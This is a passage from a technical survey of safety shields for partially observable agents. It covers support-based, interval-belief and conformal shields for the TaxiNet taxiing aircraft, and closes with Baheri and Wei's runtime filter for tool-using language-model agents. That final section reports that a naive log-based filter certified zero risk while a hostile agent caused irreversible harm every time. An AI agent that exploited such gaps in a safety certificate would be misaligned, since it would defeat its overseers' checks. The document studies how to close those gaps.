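To see why, take any POMDP with a coBüchi objective and add a new start state with two actions. "Decline" leads to a good state that the agent never leaves, and "accept" leads to the original start state. The agent can always win by declining, so it begins inside the winning region. "Accept" is in the exact set of allowed actions if and only if some strategy wins almost surely in the original POMDP. A procedure that returned the exact set would therefore solve the almost-sure coBüchi problem, which is undecidable.

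Even the exact table wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the mower knows where it is and stands at the edge of the bed. One more crossing never ruins its chances, since it can stop afterwards, so the exact shield allows every crossing. A fair learner then crosses infinitely often and fails. A reachability shield relies on fairness to succeed, but here fairness causes the failure. The shield has to forbid further crossings at some point, even though no single crossing causes the mower to fail.

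One workable design uses a smaller region. It starts by computing the supports from which the agent can stay safe forever. Until the agent's support is one of these, a reachability shield keeps such a support attainable with probability one. Once the agent reaches one, a safety shield takes over permanently. The agent tracks its support, so it knows when to switch. With a learner that keeps exploring, this design meets the coBüchi objective almost surely, but it rejects some POMDPs that an agent could win. In the six-state example where the agent wins by alternating between two actions, the support always contains bad states, so the switch never happens.

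A shield with more memory can handle that example. Besides the support, it can store the set of states that the agent claims are settled, as in the finite-memory algorithm. It then allows only pairs of an action and a next set that keep the agent within the algorithm's winning positions. In the six-state example, once the agent claims {L1, R2}, the shield forces it to alternate. The system almost surely enters the claimed set eventually, and then it never visits a bad state again. Even if this shield rejects the starting position, a strategy with unbounded memory might still win.

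The third option is to restrict the class of models. In weakly revealing POMDPs, where the agent learns the exact state infinitely often, the belief-support MDP gives the exact winning region for coBüchi objectives. An agent that can win in these models can also reach, with probability one, a support from which it can stay safe forever. The design that switches to a safety shield therefore never rejects a start from which the agent can win.

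## Shielding a taxiing aircraft whose camera can misread its position

A support-based shield relies on observations to remove states from the belief support. This works on the grids because the sensors never report something impossible. A neural network that interprets camera images is not guaranteed to avoid such errors, and if it can misread any position as any other, the shield cannot use its readings to rule out any position.

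TaxiNet is a neural network that estimates from each camera image how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway and which way it is heading. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes it as part of an experimental Boeing system that keeps the aircraft on the centreline. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) models the task with 16 states, one for each combination of five positions and three headings, and one for permanent failure. When Scarbro and Mangal computed a support-based shield for this model, the winning region was empty.

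### Three positions and no safe action

In a toy version of the problem, the aircraft is left of the centreline, on it, or right of it. The only safe action is to steer right when it is on the left, go straight when it is on the centreline, and steer left when it is on the right. Any other action takes the aircraft off the taxiway. After a safe action, the aircraft ends up at the centre with probability 0.8, and gusts push it to the left or right with probability 0.1 each. The camera reads the position correctly with probability 0.98 and gives each of the two wrong readings with probability 0.01.

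Suppose the aircraft is known to start at the centre. It goes straight, and its support becomes {left, centre, right}. Every position can produce every reading, so no camera reading narrows the support, and no action is safe in all three positions. In its first pass, the safety algorithm deletes the four supports with more than one position. In its second pass, it deletes the three single-position supports, since every safe action from them leads to the full set.

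The algorithm is correct that no position is almost surely safe, so every strategy eventually leaves the taxiway with probability one. But an aircraft that follows the camera's readings stays on the taxiway for 20 readings with probability $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$. The support-based shield treats this aircraft the same as one with a useless camera.

The real network makes far more errors. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), from which Scarbro and Mangal took their perception data, lists the network's readings for 11,108 images. The network got the position right in 62% of them. Of 398 images taken at the outermost position on one side, it read 101 correctly and 152 as the centre. It read none as a position on the opposite side, so some errors might be impossible. Ruling out those errors doesn't necessarily help, because in the toy version the support {left, centre}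 already has no safe action, even if the camera never confuses left with right.

### Intervals, beliefs and a threshold

Scarbro and Mangal keep the probabilities that the support discards, but they allow for not knowing them exactly. Their shield works in three stages.

The method first bounds the network's error rates. For each state $s$, it counts the labelled images taken there, $n_s$, and how many of these the network reads as $o$. From these counts it computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a cautious confidence interval for a proportion. If an error never occurs in 398 images, the 95% interval still runs from 0 to 0.9%, so the error is rare but possible in the model. A POMDP with such intervals in place of exact observation probabilities is called an interval POMDP.

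Second, the shield tracks every belief that fits the history and the intervals. Suppose that in the toy version each wrong reading has a probability somewhere between 0.5% and 2%, so a correct one has a probability between 96% and 99%. After the first move the camera reads "left". The lowest possible belief in left is then

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.96}{0.1\times 0.96+0.8\times 0.02+0.1\times 0.02}\approx 0.842,$$

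and the highest is 0.957. The next update has to start from this whole range. In an example from the paper with two states that never change, the belief in the first state lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the reading has probability 0.7 to 0.9 there and 0.2 to 0.4 in the other state. The new belief lies between 7/13, about 0.538, and 27/31, about 0.871.

With more states, the exact set of beliefs soon has too many corners to store. The program therefore keeps an "envelope", which records only a lower and an upper limit for each state's probability, and finds the new limits by solving linear programs. The envelope contains every belief in the exact set, plus some others, so it can make the shield too strict but not too lax. It also lets the error rates change from step to step within their intervals. On TaxiNet, the envelope's worst-case probability that an action was safe was on average about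 0.05 to 0.06 lower than the worst case found by sampling beliefs.

Third, the shield compares this worst case with a threshold $\beta$. Let $\Omega(s)$ be the set of actions that would be allowed if the aircraft knew it was in state $s$, and let $\hat{B}$ be the envelope. The shield allows an action $a$ if

$$\min_{b\in\hat{B}}\ \sum_{s\,:\,a\in\Omega(s)} b(s)\ \geq\ \beta.$$

The results depend heavily on $\beta$. In the toy version, suppose the error rates are known to be exactly 1% and the aircraft can detect when it has left the taxiway. A reading of "left" or "right" then gives a belief of 0.916 in that position, while "centre" gives 0.997. With $\beta = 0.9$, the shield always allows the action that matches the reading, and the aircraft stays on the taxiway for 20 readings in 67% of runs. With $\beta = 0.95$, the shield blocks every action as soon as the reading is "left" or "right",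 so about 98% of runs get stuck, 1% leave the taxiway and 1% complete all 20 steps. If the error rates are known only to lie between 0.5% and 2%, even $\beta = 0.9$ is too strict, because the worst-case belief after "left" is 0.842.

### A guarantee for a limited number of steps

The guarantee contains one probability inside another:

$$\Pr_D\Big[\Pr[\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}]\geq(\beta\gamma)^H\Big]\geq\lambda.$$

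The outer probability is over $D$, the random sample of labelled images. With probability at least $\lambda$, the sample gives intervals that contain all the true error rates. If they do, the aircraft stays in a chosen set $C$ of safe states for $H$ steps with probability at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$. This bound holds because an allowed action belongs to $\Omega(s)$ for the true state $s$ with probability at least $\beta$, and from any state $s$ in $C$, an action in $\Omega(s)$ keeps the aircraft in $C$ with probability at least $\gamma$. Both must happen at each of the $H$ steps.

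Several conditions apply:

- The aircraft certainly starts in $C$, and it takes only allowed actions.
- The model's transition probabilities are exactly right.
- The labelled images have the same error rates as the images in operation, and each reading depends only on the current state.

The proof also requires that no action counts as safe outside $C$, a condition the theorem omits. Without it, an action could pass the threshold because it counts as safe in states outside $C$, even though it is fatal in states inside $C$. The condition holds if failure is permanent, $\gamma$ is 1 and $C$ is as large as possible.

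The value of $\lambda$ is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities that the individual intervals are wrong. TaxiNet has 16 × 16 = 256 intervals, so for $\lambda = 0.95$ each may be wrong with probability only about 0.0002. The reported significance level for the experiments is 0.05. If this is the total for all intervals, $\lambda$ is 0.95. If it applies to each interval separately, the sum exceeds 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

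The bound weakens quickly with time. In all four benchmarks $\gamma$ is 1, so a threshold of 0.9 guarantees a probability of only $0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$ after 20 steps and about 0.00003 after 100. Guaranteeing 95% over 20 steps would need a threshold of 0.9974. The next table compares the bound with simulation results. Runs of Obstacle, a grid task described below, last 25 steps.

| Benchmark | Threshold $\beta$ | Guaranteed safety | Runs without failure | Runs that got stuck |
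|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 0.85 | 0.039 | 0.565 | 0.120 |
| TaxiNet | 0.90 | 0.122 | 0.745 | 0.215 |
| TaxiNet | 0.95 | 0.358 | 0.660 | 0.265 |
| Obstacle | 0.85 | 0.017 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Obstacle | 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Obstacle | 0.95 | 0.277 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The measured figures are much better than the bound, partly because the bound is calculated for the worst case at every step. But runs that get stuck are also counted as free of failure. On Obstacle with $\beta = 0.95$, only about 14% of runs completed the task.

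The condition about matching images is probably the hardest to meet. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* splits TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones and estimates separate error rates for each. It points out that pooling them assumes the lighting is drawn independently at every step. An aircraft taxiing in the dark gets dark images throughout, so intervals estimated from pooled images may not contain its actual error rates. Pooling more images would narrow the intervals without correcting this mismatch.

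### Results on four benchmarks

Besides TaxiNet, the tests cover Obstacle (50 states, three observations), Refuel (344 states, 29 observations) and CartPole (82 states, 82 observations), in which a cart has to balance a pole. Obstacle and Refuel are versions of the grid tasks on which Carr and colleagues had tested support-based shields. Scarbro and Mangal added noise to the observations and, in Refuel, hid from the agent whether it had crashed or run out of fuel. The original Refuel was too easy, because a trained controller solved it almost perfectly without a shield.

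In each run, a controller trained by reinforcement learning proposes actions. If the shield blocks one, the agent takes a random allowed action instead. If the shield allows no action, the run counts as stuck. In the table, "Single belief" is a shield that treats the estimated error rates as exact. "Sampled beliefs" is a shield that tracks 500 beliefs that fit the intervals, instead of the full envelope. It is faster but can miss the worst case, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. Except in the last column, each row shows percentages of 200 runs at the threshold that gave the fewest failures. The last column shows the highest percentage of completed runs at any threshold.

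| Benchmark | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed | Most completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Support-based | 9 | 91 | 0 | 0 |
| TaxiNet | Single belief | 35.5 | 15.5 | 49 | 63 |
| TaxiNet | Sampled beliefs | 26.5 | 26.5 | 47 | 60 |
| TaxiNet | Envelope | 25.5 | 21.5 | 53 | 53 |
| Obstacle | Support-based | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle | Single belief | 16 | 52.5 | 31.5 | 42 |
| Obstacle | Sampled beliefs | 8.5 | 86 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
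| Obstacle | Envelope | 5.5 | 80.5 | 14 | 31 |
| CartPole | Support-based | 1.5 | 0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| CartPole | Single belief | 1.5 | 0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| CartPole | Sampled beliefs | 0.5 | 0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| CartPole | Envelope | Too slow | | | |
| Refuel | Support-based | Too many supports | | | |
| Refuel | Single belief | 0 | 84 | 16 | 62 |
| Refuel | Sampled beliefs | 0 | 100 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Refuel | Envelope | Too slow | | | |

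On TaxiNet and Obstacle, the support-based shield has the fewest failures but never completes a run. On CartPole, where the reading nearly identifies the state, this shield does as well as the other shields. So it can work well, but it needs observations that keep the supports small.

On TaxiNet, the three shields that use probabilities each complete about half of their runs, but the aircraft still fails in a quarter or more of its 20-step runs, which is far too often for real use. The envelope has the fewest failures of the three, though its advantage over the single belief is uncertain. The researchers picked the best of nine thresholds from the same runs they report, which makes the failure rates look a little too low. In a separate set of runs, with error rates chosen to cause as many failures as possible, the lowest failure rates were 27.0% for the envelope and 29.5% for the single belief.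 The single belief completed 70% of these runs and the envelope 53.5%. The tables include no unshielded runs, so we can't tell how much any of the shields helped.

It's odd that the support-based shield fails at all on TaxiNet, since a shield with an empty winning region should block the first action. The paper doesn't explain this, but each run may have started in a state chosen at random, possibly the failure state. That would cause failures in 6.3% of runs with 16 states, 2% with 50 and 1.2% with 82, which is consistent with the observed rates given only 200 runs. If so, some of the failures on these three benchmarks would have happened with any shield.

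More elaborate shields don't always perform better. On Refuel, 97% of runs finished with a shield that uses only the latest reading, and the other 3% failed. Shields based on sampled beliefs were so restrictive that at most 18.5% of runs finished.

The methods differ more clearly in computing time. One decision on TaxiNet took 9.4 microseconds with a single belief, 21 milliseconds with sampled beliefs and 83 milliseconds with the envelope. Even the slowest is fast enough for a taxiing aircraft, but TaxiNet has only 16 states, and the envelope needs at least two linear programs per state at every step. It was already impractical for CartPole's 82 states. With the support-based shield, most of the computation is done in advance and each decision then takes microseconds, but Refuel had too many reachable supports for the advance computation to finish. Neither of the shields with a proven guarantee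 was therefore available for Refuel, the largest model.

### Betting on a winning support

The lower bound of Zhou and colleagues instead applies the support-based guarantee to only part of the belief. If a winning support holds 0.7 of the belief, the agent can act as if the true state is in that support and succeed with probability at least 0.7. This bound holds for an infinite run because the agent takes the risk only once. A threshold of 0.9 per step guarantees less than 0.7 after four steps.

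The bet needs a winning support, and the three-position aircraft has none, so its bound is zero. If the task were instead to park, and the aircraft could park safely at the centre, {centre} would be a winning support and would hold 0.997 of the belief after one "centre" reading. The method suits tasks in which the agent can reach a place where its remaining uncertainty no longer matters, so it doesn't suit an aircraft that must keep relying on a fallible camera.

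To find good bets, Zhou and colleagues modify POMCP, a planner that simulates possible futures with sampled states. Each point in the search tree also stores the exact belief support, which follows from the history. For every winning support contained in that belief support, they add an action, "commit to this support". A simulated run that commits scores 1 if its sampled state is in the chosen support and 0 if not. A run also scores 1 if it reaches a point where the whole belief support is winning. The planner can therefore compare betting now with waiting for a better bet, and the agent can stop searching at any time and take the best bet available.

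The program looks only at supports containing at least one state from a region where an agent that sees everything could succeed forever, so it doesn't compute all winning supports. The next table shows some of the results, with the number of states counted after the program combines the POMDP with an automaton for the task.

| Task | States | Success probability | Finding winning supports, seconds | Planning, seconds |
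|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hallway: reach A, never visit B | 180 | 0.254 | 0.02 | 75 |
| Small hallway: reach C and stay | 180 | 0.707 | 0.02 | 53 |
| Rocks, 4 × 4: sample a good rock, then exit | 1,024 | 0.453 | 42 | 79 |
| Rocks, 7 × 7: sample a good rock, then exit | 3,136 | 0.180 | 105 | 129 |
| Grid, 10 × 10: visit the goal forever, avoid traps | 200 | 0.726 | 0.02 | 24 |
| Grid, 50 × 50: the same | 5,000 | 0.530 | 2 | 68 |
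| Grid, 100 × 100: the same | 20,000 | 0.308 | 31 | 107 |

The low numbers could mean that the tasks are hard or that the search is weak, and there are no upper bounds to tell which. At least some of the shortfall is due to the search, because the planner gets a lower figure on the easier task of visiting the goal once than on the harder one. This happens on all four grid sizes. On the 50 × 50 grid, the figures are 0.334 and 0.530.

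The figures are also approximate, not strict bounds, because the planner estimates the belief from samples. In one logged run, 792 of 1,000 sampled states were in a winning support whose exact probability under the belief is 0.8. An exact belief update before the agent commits would fix this. The comparison with earlier planners covers only a toy example, in which a method with over-optimistic rewards predicted success with probability 1 but failed every time.

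### Treating rare errors as impossible

Deleting rare errors from the model is a simpler way to get a usable support-based shield, but it can make the shield's guarantee false. If the designer of the three-position aircraft assumes that misreadings are impossible, each reading identifies the position, every support has a safe action, and the shield's guarantee is that the aircraft can stay on the taxiway forever with probability one. The real aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway with probability one. Carr and colleagues require a model that includes everything the real system can do, and deleting errors violates this condition.

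The shield is still worth something. Suppose the deleted errors together have probability at most $\delta$ at each reading, whatever the state. On every run without such an error, the true state stays in the tracked support and the aircraft stays safe. So it survives $H$ readings with probability at least

$$(1-\delta)^H.$$

With $\delta$ at one in a million, this is 0.999 for 1,000 readings, which may well be good enough. A designer can delete rare errors as long as they replace the claim of probability one with this number. But the number is only as reliable as the evidence for $\delta$. As with the tiger's sure reports, that evidence would take about three million error-free readings, but here for each state. If the agent only has to reach its goal eventually, the designer also needs a limit on how long that takes.

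This option doesn't work for TaxiNet because the troublesome errors are common. Deleting only the error of reading the outermost position as the centre gives $\delta = 0.38$, and the bound after 20 readings is below 0.0001.

Scarbro and Mangal compared the single-belief shield with a "conformal" shield on simulated TaxiNet images. Conformal prediction turns each image into a set of positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield treats all other positions as impossible for that step. When the sets were right 99.5% of the time, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck. At 95%, no run got stuck but 75% failed. The single-belief shield completed 38% of runs, compared with at most 25% for the conformal one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of treating rare errors as impossible, because the conformal shield also ignores history.

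Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, built a filter for language models that call tools to do things such as delete a file or send a message. The filter describes the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has write permission. It uses logs of past tasks to compute an upper bound on the probability of irreversible harm within a fixed number of calls.

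In a file-system test, the logs covered 4,000 tasks, and the harmful sequences of calls never occurred in them. A filter that took the observed frequencies as exact gave these sequences probability zero and certified zero risk. A hostile agent then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter treats an action that the logs don't cover as maximally uncertain. It blocked 4.2% of the combinations of situation and action. With this filter, seven controllers, six of them small language models, caused no harm in 1,050 tasks. But an engineer must list every possible outcome of each call, and a missing outcome voids the guarantee, just as a missing transition does for a support-based shield.

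This filter assumes that the program can read all the relevant facts and that nothing else in the history affects what happens next, so it doesn't handle hidden state and tracks neither beliefs nor supports. Baheri and Wei bound the effect of small departures from this assumption. Suppose that, for the same facts and action, the probabilities of the next situation differ by at most $\eta$ in total between any two histories. The risk bound for $T$ calls then rises by at most $T\eta/2$, which is 0.1 for ten calls and $\eta = 0.02$. Logs can be used to show that $\eta$ is too large, but not to prove that it is small. If harm depends on something that none of the facts record, such as whether a file is the only copy, the filter may allow the deletion and the certificate won't include the risk.
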